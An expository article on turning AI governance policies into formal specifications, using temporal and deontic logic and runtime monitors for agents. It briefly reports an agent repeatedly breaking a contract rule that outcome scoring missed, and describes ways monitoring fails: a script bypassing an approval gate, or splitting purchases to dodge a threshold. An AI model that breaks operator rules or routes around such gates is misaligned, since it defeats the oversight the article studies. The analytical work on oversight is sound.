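# Formal links between AI governance policies and the observed behaviour of AI systems

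## What it means for a system's behaviour to satisfy a policy

A governance policy for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule or standard about how an AI system may or must behave. Laws, technical standards and companies' internal rulebooks all contain such policies. *Policy*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the word similarly but more broadly, as rules or assertions that specify how an entity should behave. Organisations that run AI systems often keep records of what those systems do. Comparing a policy with such a record is awkward because the policy is ordinary prose and the record is a list of events. Formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to describe and check the behaviour of programs, can make the comparison exact, but only if someone first restates the policy so precisely that every possible record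 either meets it or fails it.

Checking only outcomes is a poor way to tell whether a system's behaviour satisfied a policy. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) examined 456 recorded runs in which a language model served simulated customers of a telephone company. One rule forbids the model from restoring a suspended line once a record shows that the contract has ended. This situation arose in 32 runs, and the model restored the line in 30 of them. The benchmark, which scores only the outcome, counted 22 of those 30 runs as successes.

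### Systems, runs and traces

The telephone assistant is an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as database queries or emails, to complete a task. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, stress that a language model picks the actions, their order and their number during the task. The same agent may therefore take different steps each time it does the same task, so there is no single behaviour to inspect in advance. They also point out that many violations arise from a sequence of actions rather than any one step. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but sending an external email just after reading confidential data may be a leak.

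A deployment is an AI system in operation, with its model, instructions, tools, permissions and surroundings, including the people who use it. According to Huang, changing any of these components may alter the runs, so a test result from before a model update does not automatically hold afterwards.

A run is one execution of a task by a deployment, from start to end. A trace is the recorded sequence of events in a run. It always leaves out some of what happened, because somebody has to decide what counts as an event. Kaptein and colleagues leave that decision to whoever builds the system, and note that dividing a run into coarse steps limits how precisely a policy can apply.

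### One rule, two traces

Suppose an office agent answers letters from customers, and its employer's policy is that it may email a customer file outside the company only after a person approves. A specification restates a policy so precisely that each trace, or set of traces, either satisfies it or does not. To write one for the office agent, we need a way to express the order of events.

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events. Amir Pnueli introduced the version used here in 1977, for sequences that never end. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) credits Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi with the 2013 adaptation to finite traces, which suits agents, since their tasks finish. Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026), in *Tempus fugit*, a paper about a computer game that teaches the logic to beginners, give compact definitions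 of the operators. Three of them are enough for the office rule and its close relatives. Let φ be any statement that is true or false at each position in a trace:

- G φ, "always φ", is true at a position if φ is true there and at every later position.
- F φ, "eventually φ", is true at a position if φ is true there or at some later position.
- O φ, "once φ", is true at a position if φ is true there or at some earlier position.

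A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position. Logicians write this as σ ⊨ φ, where σ is the trace and φ is the formula.

The office policy becomes G(send → O approve), which means that at every position, if the agent sends the file, a person has approved by that point. The arrow means "if … then", and an if-then statement is false only where its first half is true and its second half is false. Here are two traces of five events each, with the truth of the inner statement, send → O approve, at every position.

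| Position | Trace A | send → O approve | Trace B | send → O approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read the customer's letter | true | read the customer's letter | true |
| 2 | open the file | true | open the file | true |
| 3 | ask for approval | true | ask for approval | true |
| 4 | approve | true | send | **false** |
| 5 | send | true | approve | true |

In Trace A, the agent sends nothing during the first four events, so the inner statement is true there by default. At position 5 the agent sends the file, and there is an approval at position 4. The inner statement is therefore true at every position, so Trace A satisfies the specification.

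Trace B fails at position 4, where the agent sends the file. Positions 1 to 4 contain a request for approval but no approval. The approval at position 5 comes too late, because it makes O approve true only from position 5 onward. A G formula is false if the condition inside it is false at any position.

The choice of operator affects which traces pass. If the drafter had written G(send → F approve), Trace B would pass because an approval follows the sending, and Trace A would fail because none follows its sending. F belongs in duties, such as a requirement that every request for approval eventually gets an answer. Duties and exceptions raise further difficulties.

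A trace in which the agent never sends anything also satisfies the office rule. An agent can therefore comply fully without doing any work, which is one reason to measure compliance and usefulness separately.

### Reading a verdict before the run has ended

A formula divides all possible traces into those that satisfy it and those that do not. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) therefore reduces checking a single trace to testing whether it belongs to the set of valid traces. A monitor is a program that performs this test, either on a finished record or event by event during the run.

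A monitor that follows a live run needs a third verdict besides "satisfied" and "violated". After three events of Trace A, the agent has broken no rule, but its next action could be an unapproved send. Leucker and Schallhart call the verdict here inconclusive, and think it misleading to report the rule as satisfied just because it has not been broken yet. After the fourth event of Trace B, the verdict is "violated", and no later event can change it.

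At position 4 of Trace A the verdict becomes "satisfied", also permanently, which exposes a weakness in the formula. Once a person has approved anything, O approve stays true for the rest of the run, so the agent may then send every customer file it can open, which the policy's writers did not intend. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, work with rules of the same shape (always, a risky action only if someone has approved before) and fix this by tying the approval to the particular object. For the office agent, the rule becomes G(send(x) → O approve(x)) for every file x.

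### Three strengths of claim

So far, "satisfies" relates one trace to one specification. A company that tells its customers "our agent complies with the email rule" is making a claim about the deployment, and that claim could mean three different things.

Saying that a system's behaviour satisfies a policy could mean that its recorded runs complied, which can be checked by counting violations. In Huang's telephone data, one rule limited the model to a single tool call per message. The rule applied in all 456 runs, and the model never broke it. If the records are accurate and the checking program is correct, the model complied in those 456 runs, but this alone does not show that it would comply in another.

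A stronger claim is that future runs comply with at least a stated probability. Suppose the agent breaks a rule on a fraction p of tasks. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the largest violation rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence after n tasks without a violation. Huang's 456 runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task resemble one another, so the cautious choice for n is 114, which gives a bound of about 2.6%. Using n = 456 would give 0.66%, which Huang calls optimistic. The bound shrinks slowly as n grows, and reaching 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 independent tasks without a violation. It also holds only for future tasks that resemble the tested ones, and a published collection of runs does not by itself show what mix of tasks an agent will meet in deployment.

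Some researchers include probability in the definition of compliance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) adopts a framework by Varun Bhardwaj that replaces all-or-nothing satisfaction with a probabilistic notion, on the grounds that a language model's behaviour is partly random.

The strongest claim is that every possible run complies, including runs that nobody has seen. No amount of testing can establish this. It requires an argument from how the system works, for example that the agent can send mail only through a gate (a monitor that must pass each action before the system carries it out). *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind: whatever sequence of tool calls the agent requests, every resulting execution complies with the contract from the moment it starts until it closes.

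That theorem rests on four stated assumptions, and every claim about all possible runs depends on assumptions of some kind. Huang's version for the telephone rule requires that every relevant call pass through the gate, and that the gate check the same state that the system then acts on. If the office agent can also reach the internet through a script that bypasses the mail program, the file can still get out even though the proof is valid. For some purposes, a modest count with few assumptions may be more useful than a universal claim whose assumptions nobody has checked.

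### From policy text to a claim that others can examine

Between the employer's sentence about customer files and a statement to a customer, an auditor or a regulator lie several pieces of work, by different people and programs:

policy text → specification → record → check → claim to an outsider

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar chain from specification through verification to enforcement and judge it fragile at every stage. Each step can introduce a different error, which later steps do not correct.

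Policy text can be vague or incomplete even before anyone formalises it. The office rule leaves unclear whether "outside the company" includes a contractor with a company address, and whether pasting half the file into a message counts as emailing it. A clear policy can also fail to achieve its purpose. Kaptein and colleagues doubt that a reviewer with too much to read and too little time is exercising real oversight, yet that reviewer's click satisfies the office rule as written.

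The typical error in writing a specification is a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning, like the one that let a single approval cover every file. Automatic translation often makes this error. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. The rate for governance policies could be quite different, since this is a single benchmark and it covers planning problems. Still, a drafter who cannot read the formula has no way to catch the mistake.

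Records can omit events or mislabel them, and Kekatos and colleagues encountered both problems. They ran five approval rules over AgentDojo, a public collection of recorded agent runs. Those traces contain no approval events, so the rules flagged every risky action and raised alarms in 36 of 123 ordinary, harmless runs. The keyword patterns used to label raw tool calls as events also classed some read-only calls as approvals, until the researchers corrected the patterns. With an error like that, the agent in the office example could look up the list of pending approvals, send the file without approval, and still satisfy the rule.

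Even a complete and well-labelled record contains only what the system registered. Huang therefore distinguishes between a record having shown a contract as ended and the contract having actually ended. These two properties coincide only if the records are up to date and available, and checking the trace can settle only whether the first holds.

The check itself can also be wrong. Huang compared two separately written programs on 20 rules and 456 runs, and they agreed on every rule-run pair. Because both programs used the same reading of the rules, their agreement is evidence that the code is correct, but not that the reading is. Checking was less reliable for a real product similar to the office agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that the company trained to ask the user before actions such as sending an email. In tests, it asked in 91.0% of the relevant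 cases, and in 99.9% of those involving high-stakes messages. OpenAI says the 91.0% figure understates how often the agent asked, because a large share of the counted failures were errors in the evaluation.

The last error is to claim more than the check supports, usually by replacing a weaker claim with a stronger one. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Huang applies the same caution to 49 of the 456 telephone runs, in which neither the benchmark's scoring nor any of three further detection methods found a fault. Huang declines to call these 49 runs compliant, since each method checks only for the failures it was built to find.

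## Why governance frameworks stop at values or at controls

The chain from policy to claim starts with the policy's text. Many of the best-known AI governance texts either state values, such as fairness and safety, or list controls. Management standards use "control" for any measure that affects a risk, from a committee to a piece of software. We can judge how far such a text is from a specification by asking which trace would violate one of its requirements. A useful case is Trace B from the office example, in which the agent emails a customer file before anyone approves.

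### Four texts and one bad trace

The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024), adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 countries, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under one of its five principles, AI systems should be robust and secure so that "they function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks". People could disagree about whether Trace B violates this. A privacy officer would probably call the early email inappropriate, while a manager whose customer needed the file urgently might not. Rereading the trace would not settle the disagreement, because "appropriately" is open-textured, meaning that applying it to new cases takes judgement. The phrase "appropriate to the context" appears in three of the five principles. The passage stating that people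 should know when they are interacting with an AI system comes closer to a checkable rule, because a chat log with no such notice would be fair evidence of a breach.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations, now under revision. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists outcomes that an organisation should reach, including that the system's behaviour is "monitored when in production". Trace B does not violate this. A failure to monitor would, but a trace of the agent's actions does not show whether anybody monitored them.

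Another outcome, which looks more like a threshold, is that the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". But the organisation sets that tolerance itself, and the framework supplies neither a number nor a unit. Even the framework's example of a system requirement, "the system shall respect the privacy of its users", is open to interpretation. The framework's actions therefore do not work as a checklist, and NIST states that they are not one.

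ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI systems. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. An annex lists 38 reference controls, none of which has the AI system as its grammatical subject. The subject is "the organization" in 36 of them, and the other two concern reviewing the AI policy and assigning roles.

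One control requires the organisation to decide when to keep event logs, and to keep them "at the minimum when the AI system is in use". An employer that stores Trace B complies with this control, even though the trace records a breach of its own email rule. Another control addresses behaviour much more directly. It requires the organisation to ensure that the system is used according to its intended uses and accompanying documentation. Trace B is evidence of a breach if the employer wrote the email rule into that documentation, but probably not if the documentation only describes a tool that helps staff answer letters.

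Stanford Law School's *Turning AI Governance Into Operational Infrastructure* describes a framework that ties 48 technical controls to 37 principles through 187 links, and also covers standards, risks and the phases of a system's life. The project grew out of frustration with the ambiguity of words such as "trustworthy" and "safe", and the article argues that controls without a link to a principle tend to become paperwork. Under the framework, teams "measure bias delta" (roughly, the gap in results between groups of people) during evaluation, rather than following a general instruction to monitor for bias. During operation, they count drift alerts per month (roughly, warnings that the system or its data has changed).

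These quantities can be measured, which is an advance on "fair". But the published description doesn't set a level at which either number becomes unacceptable, so a team has followed the instruction whether it finds a tiny gap or a huge one. The author writes that the ambiguity "is extinguished". That may be true of how the principles, controls and standards relate to one another, but it is not yet true of behaviour, because the framework doesn't link any of them to events in a run. An auditor can use it to find the principle behind a control, but not to reach a verdict on Trace B. An official NIST table that matches outcomes in NIST's framework to clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limit, since it connects one document to another.

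### What the reviews found

Four texts are a small sample. For a wider view, Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Effective AI Governance*, searched two computing libraries for peer-reviewed reviews of AI governance from 2020 to 2024. They found 55 articles and kept nine. Transparency, privacy and accountability came up often in the nine, but only some gave concrete organisational mechanisms, such as audit procedures, ethics committees and risk management practices.

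That is a low yield, given that a review had to contain practical recommendations, mechanisms or frameworks to be included. It also shows that this literature sets a low bar for "concrete", since it counts ethics committees, which no trace of a system's behaviour can violate. However, one person did all the screening, the search left out databases of law and public policy, and a review of reviews can miss mechanisms that appear only in the original research. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) similarly judge, in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, that NIST's framework and ISO's guidance on AI risk often lack the technical detail needed to assess compliance objectively, though they base this on earlier work and did not measure it.

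Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, ran an experiment on the NIST framework with simulated staff. They asked a language model, GPT-5.5, to play one of four roles at a consumer lender: a senior executive, a line executive, a middle manager or the owner of the AI system. The lender used either a conventional model that scores loan risk or a language-model assistant that helps staff decide on loans. Each scenario presented one of three problems: a rejected application with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or staff who relied too much on the system. They collected five responses for each of the 24 combinations of role, system and problem, for a total of 120.

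A language model also did the scoring. All 120 responses received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into tasks and naming who was responsible. Only 57 received full marks for governance value, meaning the activity would help the organisation notice, decide or correct something; only 22 did for risk reduction, which required a concrete way for the activity to make some harm less likely or less severe.

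Governance value depended heavily on rank. All 30 senior-executive responses achieved it, compared with 18 of 30 for line executives, 6 for middle managers and 3 for system owners. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which favoured responses that connected a problem to someone with the authority to act, because executives already have that authority.

Governance value was about equally common for the scoring model (27 of 60) and the assistant (30 of 60), but risk reduction was more common for the scoring model (17 of 60) than for the assistant (5 of 60). Simons and Broniatowski explain that a scoring model has scores, thresholds and overrides that a rule can apply to, while an assistant affects what staff notice and how they write up their reasons. When the problem was over-reliance on the assistant, none of the 20 responses earned full credit for risk reduction. This suggests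 that a general framework helps control a system mainly where the system already produces well-defined events. The evidence is tentative, because no lender took part and the study scored written plans, not anything that an AI system did.

### Explanations for the gap

The best-supported explanation is that management standards and rules for a running agent are different kinds of thing. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, calls this a category mismatch. Frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 define no language for policies, no set of actions and no model of how a system runs, so an organisation can satisfy one while its agent operates without meaningful checks. Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards, but the wording of ISO/IEC 42001's 38 controls supports the argument, as does its definition of a policy as an organisation's "intentions and direction",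 formally expressed by top management.

This explains why the frameworks give no verdict on Trace B, but not why so little has been developed at the more detailed levels below them. Koch has tried to address this with a method for translating standards into controls at several layers. Earlier, *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) presented a model that carries ethical principles down through the organisation to the individual AI system, and tested it with a large Finnish financial company. The model's lowest level includes items such as "performance monitoring" and "health checks", which are again tasks for staff.

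There is also good evidence that drafters avoid tying their texts to particular technologies. The OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time". Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* reports that NIST deliberately avoided defining "AI" narrowly in a draft on cybersecurity, so that it would cover everything from predictive analytics to agents. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a law firm's note on the same draft, describes the draft's contents as recommended considerations, not particular requirements.

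A technology-neutral rule can still be specific about conduct. For example, "No customer file leaves the company until a person approves" names no technology and could have applied to a clerk in 1950, but it is specific enough that a trace can violate it.

A precise rule often depends on something a third party knows or controls. The maker of a language model does not know which of an employer's files are confidential, and the employer may not control what the model's maker logs. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, describe how responsibility for harm spreads across data providers, developers, deployers and users, which scholars call the "problem of many hands". NIST acknowledges that those in charge of one part of the process often cannot see or control the others. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that practitioners at a NIST workshop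 stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors and for visibility into deployed systems. The division of duties is well documented. It is a reasonable inference that this division also affects the wording of standards, because a drafter who cannot know who will hold the records has a reason to leave the events undefined.

Political compromise is a popular but conjectural explanation for words like "appropriate" and "unreasonable". On this view, negotiators who disagree about what a system may do can still agree on a word that each of them reads differently. This is consistent with how widely the OECD and NIST consulted. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions and elsewhere helped to scope the OECD principles before governments adopted them, and NIST describes its drafting as consensus-driven, with several rounds of public comment. But broad consultation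 does not show that anyone proposed a more precise word and was overruled. Evidence of that would have to come from a source such as successive drafts or minutes of the negotiations.

There is even less evidence that lawyers and engineers write frameworks separately. Reuel and colleagues argue that turning a policy goal into a rule often takes technical expertise, and that efforts without it may be ineffective or counterproductive. This suggests that leaving engineers out would cause problems, but it doesn't show that they were left out. The OECD's expert group included members of the technical community, and NIST is a technical agency. If the two professions do work separately, it may be later, inside companies, when a compliance team buys a standard and a software team builds the agent.

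Cost is another plausible reason. An auditor can check in an afternoon that a policy exists and that management reviewed it, whereas checking behaviour takes specifications, logs and someone who can interpret them. Simons and Broniatowski similarly observe that the easiest parts of adopting a framework, such as meetings, dashboards and documentation, are often the most visible. This is their interpretation, and their experiment did not measure cost. Comparing the cost of the two kinds of audit for the same system would test this explanation directly.

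Jafari and colleagues explain the whole gap between principles and practice differently. They think organisations go wrong by treating value and responsibility as a trade-off to optimise, when the tension between them is permanent. They reviewed 88 studies, but their formal argument depends on equations for value and risk that they assumed rather than fitted to data. Their account also concerns company strategy, and would not explain why a standard does not define what counts as a violation.

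### Should standards be loose?

Some of the looseness is deliberate, for a good reason. A standard that governments negotiate over years has to outlast the systems its drafters had in mind. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019, before chatbots based on large language models were in wide use. A detailed list of forbidden actions written then would probably not have mentioned agents that send email. In a 2024 report, the OECD concluded that the principles remained fully relevant, but recommended updates to clarify some provisions and reflect generative AI. It also advises governments to regulate by outcome, which leaves organisations free to choose how to achieve it.

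Loose words also leave room for necessary judgement. A hospital and a furniture shop can both run an agent that answers letters, but appropriate handling of a customer file differs between them. Koch argues that requirements about fairness, proportionality or social impact call for judgement in context, and that reducing them to a fixed rule would lose much of their meaning. Even following the office rule could be wrong. When an emergency room doctor needs a patient's file, waiting for a clerk's approval may be the worse choice.

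But one text does not have to do both jobs, because a precise specification can sit beneath a loose standard. Whoever operates the system can then revise the specification without reopening the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 already has places for such a specification. Its reference controls, which an organisation may leave out if it justifies doing so, include documenting the requirements for new AI systems and keeping each system to its documented uses. The office employer could enter G(send(x) → O approve(x)) there, the rule that every file needs its own approval, and add an exception for emergencies once somebody has worked out how to state it. If the agent later gains the ability to share files by link, the employer can redefine "send" to include that without needing OECD ministers to agree.

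Public bodies are starting to add narrower guidance of their own. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile of its framework that would point operators of critical infrastructure to specific practices. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports on ten voluntary practices for developers of frontier AI. They cover cases during training and evaluation in which an agent acts without instruction and undermines its operator's rules or safeguards. A trace could show such an act only if the operator's rules are precise enough to tell whether an action breaks them.

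A drawback of this arrangement is that organisations write their own tests. One company might require approval for each file, and another only one approval per run. Both could conform to ISO/IEC 42001, so a customer who knows only that a company conforms cannot tell which rule applies to their file.

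## Writing duties, permissions and exceptions in logic

An organisation that writes its own rules beneath a loose standard has to decide which requirements can become rules at all. Koch proposes a form for writing each requirement down and a test of whether software can enforce it while an agent is running. The form, a "control tuple", has seven entries:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here a is the actor, x is the kind of action, r is the resource or outside effect that the rule protects, and φ is the condition under which the rule applies. The decision δ is to allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a person, only log it, or rewrite it. The control must produce evidence ε, and o is the person or department accountable for it.

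Koch's example is a purchasing agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders. One requirement is that purchases above EUR 5,000 need human approval, a figure that Koch picked for illustration. The tuple for that rule looks roughly like this:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| a, who acts | the purchasing agent |
| x, action | create a purchase order |
| r, protected resource | the company's money |
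| φ, condition | the order exceeds EUR 5,000 and nobody has approved it |
| δ, decision | escalate to a person |
| ε, evidence | approval token, requester's identity, time, tamper-proof log |
| o, owner | the purchasing department |

Under Koch's six criteria, a requirement suits enforcement during a run if the harm must be stopped before it happens, the system can observe the relevant facts in time, the rule is precise, applying it takes little social or ethical judgement, mistakes are hard to undo, and the evidence is clear. The approval rule rates "High" because the amount and the approval are both on record before the order goes out.

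Another requirement, that the ranking of suppliers remain fair, explainable and contestable, is rated "Low". People would first have to agree on what fairness between suppliers means, and even then they may not be able to tell from a single ranking whether it is fair. Koch leaves this requirement to the people who design the ranking, to periodic audits and to human review of exceptions. Parts of it could still become rules that a trace could violate, such as "every rejected supplier receives written reasons".

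Koch has not tested the method on a real system. A completed tuple can also still contain a bad rule. For example, an agent that splits a EUR 9,000 purchase into two orders of EUR 4,500 needs no approval under the tuple above. Preventing this requires a condition on the whole run, such as a limit on the total ordered from one supplier.

### What temporal formulas leave out

The approval rule is easy to write in the temporal logic used for the office agent: G(order(x) ∧ above5000(x) → O approve(x)), where ∧ means "and". Much policy text is harder to translate. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) catalogues the kinds of statement in the European Union's main law on AI. Besides duties ("shall") and prohibitions ("shall not"), these include permissions, exceptions, duties that bind only one type of actor, references to what someone believes, and vague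 phrases such as "strictly necessary".

Permissions are a problem because no trace can violate one. An agent that may export a dataset complies whether it exports the dataset or not. A permission alone therefore rules out no traces, but it matters when it conflicts with a prohibition, for instance when a project's rules allow an export that the company's rules forbid.

A temporal formula can include an exception as an extra condition. With an emergency exception, the office rule becomes G(send(x) ∧ ¬emergency → O approve(x)), where ¬ means "not". However, each new exception requires finding and rewriting every formula it affects, and the resulting formulas no longer show which sentence of the policy is the rule and which is the exception.

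Once the office agent has sent a file without approval, the G formula is permanently false. The employer may still want the agent to report the leak, which a second formula, G(leak → F report), can require. But if the specification is the conjunction of the two formulas, it is false whether or not the agent reports the leak.

A monitor can avoid this problem by checking the formulas separately, and a careful programmer can encode most exceptions and priorities by hand. Deontic logic, a formal language for obligation, permission and prohibition, builds these distinctions into its notation, so the formula stays closer to the text.

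### A duty that begins when another is broken

Under Article 16 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must ensure their systems comply with the Act's requirements. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that a system on the market does not comply must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Logicians call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it arises only when someone has breached the first. In 1963, Roderick Chisholm described the trouble such duties cause.

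Standard deontic logic, the simplest and most studied version, adds an operator for obligation to ordinary logic. Its usual symbol is O, which already means "once" here, so the formulas below use Ob. Two principles of this logic matter:

- If Ob(φ → ψ) and Ob φ are true, so is Ob ψ.
- Ob φ and Ob ¬φ are never both true.

Let c mean "the system complies" and a mean "the provider takes corrective action". The situation then has four premises:

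1. Ob c: the system ought to comply.
2. ¬c → Ob a: if it does not comply, the provider ought to take corrective action.
3. Ob(c → ¬a): it ought to be that if the system complies, the provider takes no corrective action.
4. ¬c: the system does not comply.

Premises 2 and 4 imply Ob a, meaning that the provider must take corrective action. Premises 1 and 3, with the first principle, imply Ob ¬a, meaning that the provider must not take it. The second principle rules out having both duties, so the result is a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a compliance program using these premises could derive any duty.

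Premise 3 is the most doubtful of the four. Lawniczak and Benzmüller treat it as implicit in the Act, but acknowledge in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". If the premise becomes c → ¬Ob a, the contradiction disappears, because the system does not comply and the premise's condition is therefore not met. Standard deontic logic still combines Ob c and Ob a into Ob(c ∧ a), an odd duty to have a compliant system and also to correct or recall it.

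Writing Article 20 as Ob(¬c → a), with the operator outside the conditional, does not help either. The formula already follows from Ob c, so it adds nothing, and a duty to act no longer follows from the breach.

Dyadic deontic logic solves the problem by giving the obligation operator a second argument, which states the circumstances. Ob(a | ¬c) means that corrective action is obligatory given non-compliance. A common way to define such statements is to rank possible situations from best to worst. Ob(ψ | φ) is then true if ψ holds in all the best of the situations where φ holds.

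For the AI Act, a compliant system that the provider leaves alone ranks first, a non-compliant system that the provider corrects ranks second, and a non-compliant system that the provider leaves alone ranks last. A compliant system that the provider recalls can rank anywhere below first. The best situation overall has a compliant system, so the duty to comply holds. The best non-compliant situation includes corrective action, so Ob(a | ¬c) holds. The best compliant situation includes no corrective action, so Ob(¬a | c) holds. All three duties are consistent with each other and with the fact that the system does not comply. That fact determines only which condition applies.

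Lawniczak and Benzmüller used a related dyadic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, which also separates ideal duties from actual ones. They used the proof-checking program Isabelle to encode a version of the Article 20 case in which the corrective action is to inform the authorities. Isabelle found the rules consistent and derived the expected duty. The researchers also checked whether the rules implied a duty to kill everyone, as contradictory rules would, and Isabelle found a counterexample.

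That success covers a few selected passages in simplified form. Article 20 applies when a provider has reason to believe that a system does not comply, but the encoded duty applies whenever it does not comply. A provider that fails to act on a fault it has no sign of would therefore breach the encoded duty but not Article 20. The tools performed poorly when the researchers tried to represent who must act, and for one established logic of agency they could not find a model to confirm that the rules were consistent. Carmo and Jones's logic has itself needed repair. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites a conflict between some of the logic's conditions, which Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen reported in 2017, and a revised version from 2022.

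### Rules that give way to other rules

Defeasible logic handles exceptions more directly. Its rules support a conclusion unless a stronger rule defeats them. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes a deontic version in which each rule has the form r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c, where r is the rule's name, a₁ to aₙ are its premises, and c is its conclusion, which can be a duty, a prohibition or a permission. A separate list, the superiority relation, records which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

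The office policy, with an added rule for files that a court has frozen, could look like this:

- r₁: file(x) ⇒ forbidden send(x)
- r₂: file(x), approved(x) ⇒ permitted send(x)
- r₃: file(x), frozen(x) ⇒ forbidden send(x)
- r₂ beats r₁, and r₃ beats r₂.

Suppose a person has approved a file that no court has frozen. To prove that the agent may send it, we need a rule that applies and supports this conclusion, and r₂ does both. We must also show that each rule for the opposite conclusion either is beaten or does not apply. Rule r₁ applies but r₂ beats it, and r₃ does not apply, so the agent may send the file. If a court then freezes the file, r₃ applies and beats r₂, so sending becomes forbidden. The drafter could add this court exception with one new rule and one new priority, without changing the existing ones.

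If the drafter forgets to rank r₂ and r₃, neither conclusion can be proved for a file that is both approved and frozen. This is safer than a contradiction, from which any conclusion would follow, but a gate would still need a default, such as refusing the action.

The AI Act case also no longer produces conflicting duties. Its rules are ⇒ Ob c, ¬c ⇒ Ob a and c ⇒ Ob ¬a. The third rule does not apply because the system does not comply, and a duty to comply does not make c true. The original duty, now broken, and the duty to take corrective action remain.

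In both dyadic and defeasible logic, a person has to set the priorities, for example by deciding that a court order outranks a manager's approval. When the rules come from a statute, that decision is a legal judgement.

### Three machine-readable forms

An agent's software needs these rules in a format it can process, and recent proposals vary widely in how much of the logic they keep.

In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) argue that common policy languages such as Rego and Cedar can decide whether software may perform an action, but cannot express duties that come with the permission. Their own system, AgenticRei, can. For example, it can allow an agent to install software on a managed machine but require it to notify the head of security. The system records the duty with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses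 it. It also has dispensations, which waive a duty, and named priorities between rules.

Their fullest example is a payments agent. It is prohibited from making a high-value payment on its own authority, but a permission based on the treasury's approval overrides that prohibition. Each payment under this permission carries a duty to file a report with the financial authorities, and a dispensation waives this duty for exempt customers.

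*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) puts an agent's rules into a card, a structured file that accompanies the agent. Each rule names a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect (allow, deny or escalate). The card also lists duties, the evidence each rule requires, and exceptions. Each exception needs a named approver, a reason and an expiry time. The card links its sections to parts of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, so a reader can trace a rule to the standard behind it. The paper leaves a formal semantics, an exact definition of what a card's rules jointly mean, to future work.

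*Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026) describes a method of that name for checking evidence about an AI service's decisions. A person writes each obligation as a structured record, and a compiler turns the record into a constraint check. For every decision, the service produces a graph of evidence linking the decision to items such as its explanation, its log entry and the model that made it. The checks then report anything missing or out of bounds. For example, one rule applies to a system that shares computing time between two research groups. It divides the difference between the groups' hours by the larger allocation and reports a violation if the result exceeds a declared limit. An organisation can switch sets of checks for different jurisdictions without changing the service.

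| Form | What it can express | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| AgenticRei (Joshi and colleagues) | permissions, prohibitions, duties that follow from a permission, waivers, priorities between rules | a prototype and five worked policies; decisions in under 10 milliseconds; simulated credential checks |
| Policy Cards (Mavračić) | allow, deny or escalate; duties; time-limited exceptions; required evidence | example cards for banking, healthcare and defence, which pass an automatic format check |
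| Ontological Knowledge Blocks (Sharma and Kunkel) | required evidence and its type, numerical limits, interchangeable sets of checks | 24 checking runs on handmade cases from one domain |

The tests show little more than that software can process these formats. Sharma and Kunkel found that combining two sets of checks caught every failure that either set caught, but this follows from how they defined combination. Their abstract gives a maximum checking time of 100.3 milliseconds, but their detailed results include a run of 270.4 milliseconds. None of the three projects measured whether an agent behaved better under its rules, or whether people who knew the original policy agreed with the encoding.

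Mavračić gives three payment rules for a bank's agent. They allow low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to known recipients, escalate risky payments, and deny payments with problems such as a failed identity check. None of them covers a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a known recipient, so its treatment depends on some further rule or default.

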